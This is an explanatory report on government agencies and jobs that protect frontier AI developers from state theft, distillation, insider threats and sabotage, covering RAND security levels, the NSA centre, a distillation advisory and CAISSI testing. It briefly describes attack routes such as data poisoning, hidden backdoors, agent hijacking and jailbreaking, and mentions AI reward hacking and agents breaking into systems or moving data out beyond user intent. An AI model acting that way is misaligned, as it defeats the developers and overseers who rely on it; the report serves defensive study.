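# Government security and intelligence jobs that protect AI

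## What is protected, from whom, and by which bodies

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some government staff work to stop hostile states from stealing, copying or sabotaging what these companies hold. These staff trace foreign hackers, warn companies, test models, investigate thefts, and advise on network security, building security and employee vetting.

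In the United States, most of these jobs are at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends classified systems; CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles civilian cyber defence; and the FBI. The United Kingdom has the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the AI Security Institute (AISI). All of them deal with the state threat, meaning spying, theft or sabotage by a foreign government or people working for it. Counterintelligence officers have long worked to find and stop foreign spying, but they have been protecting AI developers for only a few years.

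### What there is to steal or damage

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they are the product of everything the developer paid for. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid. With the weights, enough computing power and a description of the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights themselves, a thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. By 2024 at least one leading model had already leaked. Because the weights run to terabytes, it is comparatively easy to notice someone copying them out of the developer's systems.

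Training methods and code have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that an important technique may fit into a few sentences, so it can leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Better methods are also very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023 they halved the computing power needed for a given language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Unlike stolen weights, which give thieves one model, a stolen method improves every model they train afterwards, if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it.

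The last items to protect are training data and data centres. Much training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so keeping it secret matters less than preventing tampering. An attacker who can slip material into the data may be able to change how the model behaves. Data centres need protection because they hold the model's weights and because an attacker could stop the work there.

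### Four routes of attack

Intrusion means getting into a developer's systems or premises without permission. RAND listed 38 ways of reaching model weights, most of them some form of intrusion, and found evidence that attackers had already used the great majority against real targets. Some are simple, such as exploiting outdated software or using an exposed password. Others need a state's resources. These include reading the faint signals that equipment gives off, tampering with hardware before delivery and, at the extreme, military takeover. Attackers can also do a lot with cheap tools, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says gives them full remote control of a device.

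An insider threat is harm done by someone with legitimate access, and a state can create one through bribery, extortion or getting its own candidate hired. The best-known case so far is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets. Insiders can also do harm unintentionally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated human intelligence and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. Careless conversation was one of their main worries. The panel was small, but RAND's earlier interviewees also agreed that the insider problem was serious, though they disagreed about much else.

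Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers do it legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. It becomes a copying threat when an outsider breaks the owner's terms by opening accounts, sending the model a great many questions and training their own model to reproduce the answers. Firewalls and locked server rooms don't stop this because the outsider never breaks in, so the defender has to pick out suspicious customers among ordinary ones. In 2024 most of RAND's experts said they were unsure how feasible such AI-specific attacks were. By September 2026 the US government had issued an advisory on distillation.

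A state may sabotage a rival's AI just to slow the rival down. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft by an industry task force, includes poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in its threat model. According to the draft, even the best available screening of outside data is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. RAND left sabotage out of its 2024 report to concentrate on theft, so the field's most widely used yardstick offers little guidance on sabotage.

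### Why a company struggles alone, and what a government can add

Part of the difficulty is scale. For the hardest case, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's figures for real states are older and rougher, but they make the assumption plausible. The US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and estimates for North Korea ran from $400 million to $800 million. RAND also inferred from testimony by Christopher Wray, then FBI director, that China had more than 175,000 hackers, but that figure is not a direct count.

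States also reuse their tools and infrastructure, so attacking one more target costs them little. A company that assumes breaking into its systems would cost more than its secrets are worth might therefore be wrong. Developers can't learn much about the best attackers from public cases. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A security team that plans from published incidents will therefore tend to underestimate its opponent.

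Intelligence agencies can watch the attackers themselves, sometimes before an attack reaches its target, and pass on what to look for. Governments also have legal powers that no company has. A developer can fire or sue an employee, but it cannot obtain a search warrant or arrest anyone. Governments can also provide experts with a security clearance, an official decision that a person may see classified information up to a given level. These experts can read secret reports on an attacker's methods and turn them into advice that an uncleared engineer can use.

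Vetting is the least settled part. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff screening, which they describe as the strongest approximation of government clearance that is feasible for private developers. They leave open whether it would suffice, or whether developers would need classified contracts, information sharing or new legislation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly suggest that some of the top levels of protection might be out of reach without government help. Neither work tests whether that help is needed.

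Governments also have reason to be modest about how much they can do to protect AI. RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security start with US intelligence agencies. Developers also have to carry out nearly all of RAND's recommended measures on their own networks, with or without official advice.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that the field commonly uses. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker a system can probably withstand, and includes the measures of the levels below it. The table's SL5 examples come from the draft by Thiergart and colleagues.

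| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Very few people with access to weights, several approvals for sensitive steps, an insider threat programme |
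| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount over 100 such operations a year | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, shielded buildings, two-person rules |

The levels rest on expert judgement. The 32 people RAND interviewed agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about states, which affects SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most for government work. RAND said the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

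There is little public evidence of which security levels developers have reached. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, using a parallel scale for training methods, wrote that the measures at the lower levels match good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". No audit supports that estimate. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5, the highest level, by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The date suggests that its members do not think any developer has reached SL5 yet. Hardware is part of the reason for the delay, since the draft finds that current commercial AI chips lack some of the necessary protections and that chipmakers need years to add them.

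### The federal change of name

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The Commerce Department's centre, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI, became CAISSI.

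In the passage reprinted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order gives "Super Intelligence" the same scope that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so the official term now includes even simple forecasting programs. Researchers use the word for a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every domain.

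The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised companies that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private parties. The order requires the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition by late November 2026, but only Congress can adopt one. The Marine Corps told its personnel in October that the new name does not change security rules either, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Job seekers therefore need to search for vacancies under both names.

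### Four kinds of work under one label

"AI security" in a job title can refer to four kinds of work. The first is helping private developers protect their weights, methods, data and sites from states. The second is making sure that a ministry or an army can trust the AI systems it runs. The third is measuring what models could do for attackers, such as whether a new model can discover software flaws or help with a biological weapon. The fourth is using models to analyze intelligence, such as intercepted messages or satellite images. The last three protect a developer only indirectly, if at all.

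Official descriptions can make it hard to tell whose systems a body protects. The stated mission of the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center covers national security systems and the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the military. However, the *Super Intelligence Security Center* page defines the field as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which would apply equally well to a frontier developer. Commercial developers are the centre's partners, and an applicant who wants to work with them could ask how much of a given team's time they get.

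At CAISSI, a centre within the standards institute NIST, the cyber and chemical-biological teams measure dangerous capabilities, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The agent security team looks for ways to hijack AI systems and writes guidance on building them safely. The same people may do both kinds of work, which makes sense because tests of a model's hacking skill also help defenders see what they may soon face. By contrast, the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, known until November 2026 as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, mainly uses AI. It supports the Maven Smart System and a military data platform, ExecutiveGov reported.

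### The main bodies and their powers

The table adds one body to those already named, the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical and personnel security.

| Body | Parent | Legal basis | What it can compel | Typical jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Center (now Super Intelligence Security Center) | NSA, in the Defense Department | Act of Congress | Nothing from developers | Threat analysts, vulnerability researchers, partnership staff |
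| CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Executive action; no authorising statute as of June 2026 | Nothing; developers take part voluntarily | Research engineers, cyber and biosecurity experts, measurement scientists |
| CISA | Department of Homeland Security | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018 | Security measures at civilian federal agencies; limited subpoena powers over companies | Incident responders, vulnerability analysts, industry advisers |
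| FBI | Justice Department | General investigative statutes; Economic Espionage Act of 1996 for trade secrets | Records and searches, through subpoenas and warrants; it can also make arrests | Special agents, intelligence analysts, computer scientists |
| NCSC | GCHQ, under the Foreign Secretary | Intelligence Services Act 1994 | Nothing from developers; it advises | Incident managers, security researchers, sector advisers |
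| NPSA | MI5, under the Home Secretary | Security Service Act 1989 | Nothing from developers; it advises | Personnel and physical security advisers |
| AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute of its own | Nothing; developers give access voluntarily | Research engineers, research scientists, cyber specialists |

Only the FBI has broad powers to make a developer hand over material, and it can use them only in a case involving a suspected crime or foreign intelligence. The other bodies need companies to find them useful and trust them enough to give them access. None of the bodies, including the FBI, can order a developer to reach a particular RAND security level.

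US policy in 2026 has kept to this voluntary model. In June, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries and to work with companies to harden private systems. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* described the resulting framework for developers as voluntary and reported that the NSA uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models.

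A bipartisan House discussion draft of June 2026 would write the Commerce centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. The centre's guidelines and standards would remain voluntary.

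## Turning intelligence into warnings and guidance at the NSA

Because the NSA has no power over AI developers, its staff protect them mainly by telling them what foreign attackers are doing and how to stop it. The unit that deals with AI companies is the Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly the AI Security Center.

### From an intercepted message to a warning

The work starts with analysts who may never meet anyone from an AI company. Language analysts translate foreign messages, network analysts trace the servers and accounts that hackers use, and intelligence analysts work out who is behind an operation. For AI targets, someone must also be able to tell whether a file that a foreign group is passing around is a routine script or a valuable training method. Demand for this work has probably grown since June 2026, when President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11, the White House's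 *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It directs the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States.

Someone then has to remove anything that would expose a source. Suppose analysts read messages in which foreign hackers discuss a flaw in a developer's remote-login software. If the NSA quoted those messages in a warning, the hackers could learn that it was reading them and switch to another channel. Reporting staff therefore write a second version, which gives the flaw and the fix but not how the NSA found out. Intelligence agencies call this a tearline, from the practice of printing it below a line where the reader could tear the page. Classification officers check the result. Lawyers and compliance staff check how it treats Americans,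 since US companies count as "US persons", whose names the NSA normally masks in its intelligence reports. The drawback is that engineers have to decide how far to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

A public warning often carries the names of several agencies, and policy staff, technical writers and lawyers from each have to agree on the wording. The FBI contributes what it has learned from investigations, and CISA contributes what it has seen on civilian networks. In October 2026, for example, the AI Security Center joined CAISSI, CISA and others in publishing ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing (NSA, 2026). In these incidents, an AI agent does something with real effects that its user did not intend, such as breaking into another system or moving sensitive data out. This suggests that the centre's staff will also work on problems other than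 foreign spying and theft.

The agencies also have to decide who may read the text. Cyber defenders label documents on a "traffic light" scale, from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. A public document reaches small developers and cloud companies that have no contact at the NSA, but attackers also read it and change their methods. A classified document can include more detail, but only people with clearances can use it. Release managers and the analysts who wrote the original report often disagree about this, and much of the job is settling the disagreement while the warning is still useful.

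After the NSA issues a warning, its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center handles the follow-up with private companies. The center, which includes the AI Security Center, works mostly with defence contractors. Its partnership managers stay in touch with the companies, while threat analysts and vulnerability engineers answer technical questions. A company that searches its logs for the signs described in a warning may find something new, which the NSA's analysts can then follow abroad.

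Information also comes from the companies. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) at the White House disclosed in a joint statement that US AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Cryptographers have to make that kind of judgement, and the NSA employs many of them.

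### What Congress asked the centre to do

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's outgoing director, announced the agency's AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, as Fortune reported in *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). An NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem, according to a news report quoted in security technologist Bruce Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*. Nakasone planned for the centre to bring together the agency's existing AI security work. The partners he named included industry, national laboratories, universities and "select foreign partners", according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*.

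Nakasone did not say who would run the centre or how many people would work there. In *NSA's new project takes aim at foreign AI hacks* (2023), Axios expected much of the work to concern the safe use of AI by intelligence agencies and defence contractors. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Axios that the government had too few people who could secure AI systems, and that a single centre could at least put them on the most important problems. According to the U.S. Air Force, by 2024 Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, was describing protecting intellectual property as an area where the NSA could add value.

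The U.S. Congress gave the centre a legal basis in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, part of the yearly defence authorisation act, which became law on 23 December 2024. Section 6504 gives the centre two functions, and the director can add more. The first is to develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or learning to manipulate it, in order to undermine its security. The second is to promote secure adoption of AI among defence contractors and managers of national security systems. Congress had not yet mentioned commercial frontier developers.

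The section also bars the director from closing the centre before 23 December 2027, three years after enactment. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report giving the reasons. The section does not set the centre's budget or staffing, so a director could still shrink it.

A year later, the U.S. Congress passed *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), which added the job that matters most to developers, writing security guidance to defend AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The guidance has to identify weaknesses in advanced AI, including vulnerability to sabotage, and the parts of the supply chain that would most help a hostile state if it gained access to them. It also has to include strategies for detecting and recovering from attacks.

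### The playbook that Congress did not pass

H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, introduced in the House in June 2025, would have gone further than Section 6601 by requiring the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook". S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, introduced in the Senate that November, replaced the playbook with guidance but kept firm deadlines. Section 6601, enacted in December, resembles the Senate bill without most of its obligations.

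| | H.R. 3919 (House bill) | S. 3202 (Senate bill) | Section 6601 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | "AI Security Playbook" | Security guidance | Security guidance |
| Contact with developers | Director must consult them, with interviews and site visits | The same | Director may collaborate with them on a voluntary basis |
| Specific measures | Covers weights, staff vetting and counterintelligence within a study of a secure government project | Procedures for weights, staff vetting, network access and counterintelligence | No list of measures |
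| Larger government role | Director must say which security levels would need it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | Director may choose classified release |

All three texts leave developers free to refuse. Either bill would have required NSA staff to approach the leading companies and report to Congress by a fixed date, whereas section 6601 lets the director decide how much of this they do. It also lets the director offer computing resources for joint work on model safety and security, which neither bill mentioned.

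The biggest loss is the House bill's provision on government involvement. It would have had the NSA identify any level of security that companies could not reach without substantial government help, and describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. This is close to the question that the SL5 task force left open, and a detailed answer would be useful to have before an emergency. Some developers might have read the provision as a draft plan for a government takeover. The drafters seem to have anticipated this worry, because they added a clause saying that this part of the bill did not authorise any regulation or enforcement.

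It is unclear whether the NSA has finished the section 6601 guidance. Congress set no deadline, and a classified version could be in use without the public knowing. Two documents that the NSA helped publish in autumn 2026 cover only part of the subject. Its September advisory covers distillation, and the October practices cover AI systems that act outside their users' intent. Applicants for a post at the centre could reasonably ask at interview who is writing the rest.

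### What NSPM-11 orders

The president's June 2026 memorandum gave four officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" that would help secure the most advanced US AI, including from malicious distillation. The officials are the defence secretary, the energy secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA. They must work through the AI Security Center and consult the president's science adviser.

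NSPM-11 lists what a partnership may include, and each item implies a different kind of job:

- Threat analysts share intelligence on attackers.
- Red teams, whose members play the attacker, test AI systems together with company staff.
- Personnel security specialists help with vetting, a separate matter from giving company staff clearances.
- Researchers take on security work that the private sector cannot do alone.
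- Physical and cyber security engineers help to protect data centres.

The memorandum also allows the centre to give developers technical support of the kind defence contractors receive. This is a real change for developers with no military business, since the NSA's free services for companies have largely been for contractors. But such support is only among the things partnerships "may" include, and funding depends on Congress, so an official could satisfy the order with a few meetings or build a large programme. By December, ONCD, NSA and CISA were writing of an "unprecedented level of partnership and collaboration" with AI companies, but they were describing the government's own work and gave no measure of results.

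Other parts of NSPM-11 protect the government's own AI. The NSA director shares responsibility for a strategy that sets baseline security practices across defence and intelligence agencies, and for standard methods of testing the systems they use. Officials must also plan new high-security computing facilities for government use. These tasks had their own deadlines and need much the same skills as the centre's work with developers, so they may well take time away from that work.

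The NSA also helps designate covered frontier models and is a customer of the companies it advises. Infobae, carrying a Washington Post report in Spanish, wrote that the agency had bypassed a Pentagon ban on Anthropic to use its Mythos model. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may make exceptions for purposes such as sharing threat intelligence. A developer could therefore be in a contract dispute with the Defense Department while receiving security advice from an agency inside it. Partnership staff will need to convince the developer's lawyers that the two are separate.

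### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026, NSA, CISA and the FBI published a warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, through millions of requests to US models since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of the six companies' AI development and say that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

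In the advisory, the agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product. They list a dozen US models that DeepSeek targeted and the skills it copied, from legal work to writing. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained this way.

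The agencies reveal much less about how they know this. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no account records, no volumes for each company and no comparison of outputs. The only document the agencies cite there is DeepSeek's own technical report, for the cost figure. They make the claim about the Chinese government twice without giving grounds for it. US intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, but the agencies do not say whether they mean it that way here. They may be leaving out evidence to protect sources, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are withholding strong evidence or have only weak evidence.

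Some details are also inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 itself first appeared in January 2025, before that period ended. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models, which may explain part of the confusion but not the stated dates. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. These problems don't show that the main accusation is false, but they do suggest that nobody checked the lists closely against release dates and licences, which an analyst with AI knowledge could have done in an afternoon.

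The claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' work rests on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone can't establish it. A few billion tokens is very little compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Still, a small amount of good material can matter a great deal late in training. DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason with about 800,000 examples from R1. The copied answers could have been valuable without being the main reason for the Chinese models' quality.

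The practical advice is easier to assess. The agencies tell developers to look for unusual prompts, accounts and networks, and give three signs in particular:

- an account uses far more than its subscription would lead one to expect
- a new account runs at its maximum allowance from the start
- traffic reaches the scale of a large business

Honest customers can set off all three, for instance a start-up running automated tests, so a developer would want several signs together before acting.

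The agencies then recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, to make them less useful for training. Unlike blocking an account, this doesn't tell the copier that the developer has noticed. However, a customer wrongly under suspicion gets worse answers without knowing why, and the agencies report that copiers check the quality of what they receive. Last, the agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see. This deserves the most attention, because the accused companies spread their requests across many services and use intermediaries that hide who is asking, so no single provider sees the whole campaign. An agency with foreign intelligence and contacts at every provider is well placed to connect the pieces.

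### Whether distillation is theft

Defense One reported the advisory under the headline *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026). The agencies are more careful in their summary. They accuse companies of breaching US developers' terms of use, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique.

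DeepSeek had already denied a narrower charge, that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Its researchers made the denial in exchanges with the reviewers of their 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, though they said the model's web data would have contained some AI-generated text. The denial concerned only OpenAI and the original R1, so it did not address Claude or the five other companies.

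Those who reject the word "theft" point out that the copier pays for answers the service is designed to give, and that the owner still has its model. US trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, which is roughly what a copier does when it works out a model's abilities from its answers. Many critics also object to hearing the complaint from companies that trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. The opposing argument is based on deception, since the same law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and a company that hides its identity to get around a ban is not an ordinary customer. It is less clear whether a model's abilities count as a secret when anyone can buy access to them.

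The meaning of "technology theft" affects what the NSA may be expected to do. H.R. 3919 and S. 3202 defined it to include unauthorised replication through "exploitation of public interfaces", which seems broad enough to cover distillation. Section 6601 uses the term without defining it. NSPM-11 settles the question in practice for the centre's staff by listing malicious distillation among the threats they should help companies resist. They can do this without deciding whether anyone has committed a crime.

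### General Rudd's reorganisation

A reorganisation reported the same month could move the centre. General Joshua Rudd, who became director in March 2026, is replacing the NSA's directorates with five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). Matishak's anonymous sources said the aim was to get intelligence to military users faster. Infobae was less sure that the new bodies would replace the directorates, and said they might be added on top of them.

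Rudd told the workforce about the plan in early September, with implementation to begin around mid-October and full operation set for January 2027. By 18 September he had chosen the mission directors but had not named them publicly, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). Each would have roughly the authority of a deputy director. An AI chief of that rank could get money and staff for AI security more easily than the head of a small centre can, though the job might focus more on using AI for intelligence work.

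Former staff have doubts about the NSA's current reorganisation. One told the Washington Post that Rudd's team was "begging people to come back, especially leaders", and that it would "rush into reversible decisions" because it didn't know how to carry out the plan (quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*). Thomas Drake, a former NSA executive who became a whistleblower, told Between The Lines that nobody had explained who would control money, people and data (*Trump NSA Restructuring Plan is a Poor Substitute for Meaningful Reform*). The agency's record supports some of these doubts. Its last big reorganisation, NSA21, began in 2016 and was scheduled to take two years, but a former official called it still unfinished, and many staff consider it a failure. The need for people is an advantage for someone with scarce skills, but a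 new recruit may find that the manager who made the offer has moved.

Matishak's sources could not say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The NSA's website still listed the AI Security Center as part of it in November 2026, as did the site's menus in December, but these pages may lag behind internal changes. The law is a better guide, since section 6504 requires the AI Security Center to be within the Collaboration Center. Rudd could move both under the AI or cybersecurity chief, but separating them would seem to require a change in the law.

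On 17 November the NSA's classified internal network failed, and the agency temporarily told most headquarters staff to stay away, according to Soha's *Mạng tuyệt mật của Mỹ bất ngờ tê liệt*, which drew on CNN. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said some systems had not restarted after staff patched serious software flaws. AI tools had reportedly helped researchers find the flaws. Officials reported no sign of an attack.

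### One agency that both exploits and repairs flaws

The NSA exploits software flaws to break into foreign systems, and it also helps Americans repair such flaws. Critics have long objected that these roles conflict, because telling a software maker about a flaw may cost the agency's hackers a way in, while keeping it secret leaves US companies that run the same software exposed. An AI developer that shows the NSA a weakness in its network might therefore wonder whether the agency will help fix the flaw or keep it for its own hacking.

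The best-known case supports the worry. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Security researchers and former officials traced the tool to the NSA. Within weeks other attackers had used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix before the outbreak, but many organisations had not installed it.

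Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several government agencies decide whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it for intelligence and military use. The NSA runs the process's secretariat. In 2015 the agency said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its own review. That figure is only partly reassuring, because it does not show how serious the undisclosed flaws were or how long the NSA used a flaw before reporting it.

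The better defence of the arrangement is that attackers have skills and intelligence that defenders can use. People who break into well-guarded networks know which protections slow them down, and the NSA promises "a hacker mindset" in its description of the AI Security Center. Defenders also learn from the attacking side's intelligence which flaws foreign hackers are already using. The two sides' interests mostly coincide in those cases, because a flaw that a rival already knows about is less valuable as a secret and more dangerous to leave open.

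As AI models find flaws faster, they could shrink the stock of exploits that governments rely on (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). The case for prompt disclosure is then stronger, because a flaw that others will soon discover is hardly worth keeping secret. In *After the Flood* (2026), Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, argues that the coming flood of flaws calls for changes to the government's process for keeping them.

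One new channel is Gold Eagle, a clearing house for flaws found by AI, which aims to check reports, remove duplicates and speed up repairs. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government had oversold the programme, though it could help organisations decide what to repair first. Faster disclosure also has risks, as the NSA's failed network showed. Repairs for AI-discovered flaws caused outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies in autumn 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

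The NSA's offensive side is also growing. Rudd has revived Tailored Access Operations, the agency's elite hacking unit, and a former official expected its budget to rise significantly from October 2026. Rudd also leads US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, which requested $138 million for AI in cyber operations in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). Under the new structure, the hacking unit should answer to the global intelligence chief, while cybersecurity gets its own chief. That gives the defenders a senior representative in disputes over how to handle a flaw, but both chiefs report to Rudd. Before sharing anything, a developer that wants firmer protection can ask for written terms on who inside the NSA will see its information and whether they may use it for operations.

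## Testing models and writing security practice at the US Commerce Department

CAISSI's staff test AI models, often before release, and write guidance for the companies that build them. They rarely deal with spies. The centre is industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It leads the government's unclassified evaluations and focuses on risks that staff can demonstrate, such as models helping with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons.

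### The six teams

NIST lists six small teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September 2026. Only Agent Security and Partnerships work directly on making AI systems harder to attack.

| Team | Main tasks | Link to protecting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security | Tests for hijacking, jailbreaking, data poisoning and reward hacking; writes guidelines for secure development | Direct |
| Partnerships | Manages agreements with developers; writes security guidelines; works on voluntary standards | Direct, through the guidelines |
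| Cyber | Measures how well models find software flaws, write exploits and automate attacks | Shows what attackers could do with a model |
| Chem/Bio | Measures what models can do in chemistry and biology, such as designing molecules | Shows what attackers could do with a model |
| Frontier Assessment | Compares US and foreign models; works with developers on tests before release; briefs officials | Shows what a rival would gain, and how close it already is |
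| Applied Systems | Studies AI in everyday use; checks whether tests measure what they claim to | Indirect, through better tests |

Agent hijacking means planting instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent works for the attacker. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model gives an answer its developer trained it to withhold. Reward hacking means that a model, without any attacker involved, finds a way to score well without doing the task.

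No team lists protecting model weights from theft or inspecting a developer's network and buildings among its tasks. A CAISI engineer can tell a company that its agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, but the company has to find out from someone else if a foreign intelligence service is reading its email. The Cyber team's results still matter for security planning. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a hostile state has a stronger reason to steal it, and the developer has a stronger reason to pay for better protection.

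### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation of an unreleased model starts with a voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024 and have renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the three new agreements later in May without giving a reason. The removal makes it harder for outsiders to check what each company promised.

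The developer then gives the testers access to the model, often in a version with some or all safeguards removed. If an ordinary model refuses to write an exploit, the testers still don't know whether it can write one. A thief who has the weights can also train the refusals away, so the weakened version shows more accurately what damage a theft could do. The testers also need the version that customers will use, to find out whether the safeguards work.

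A developer can give testers access without handing over the weights by keeping the model on its own servers and letting them send requests through an account. This avoids creating another copy that someone could steal. The May announcement does not specify which arrangement each company uses.

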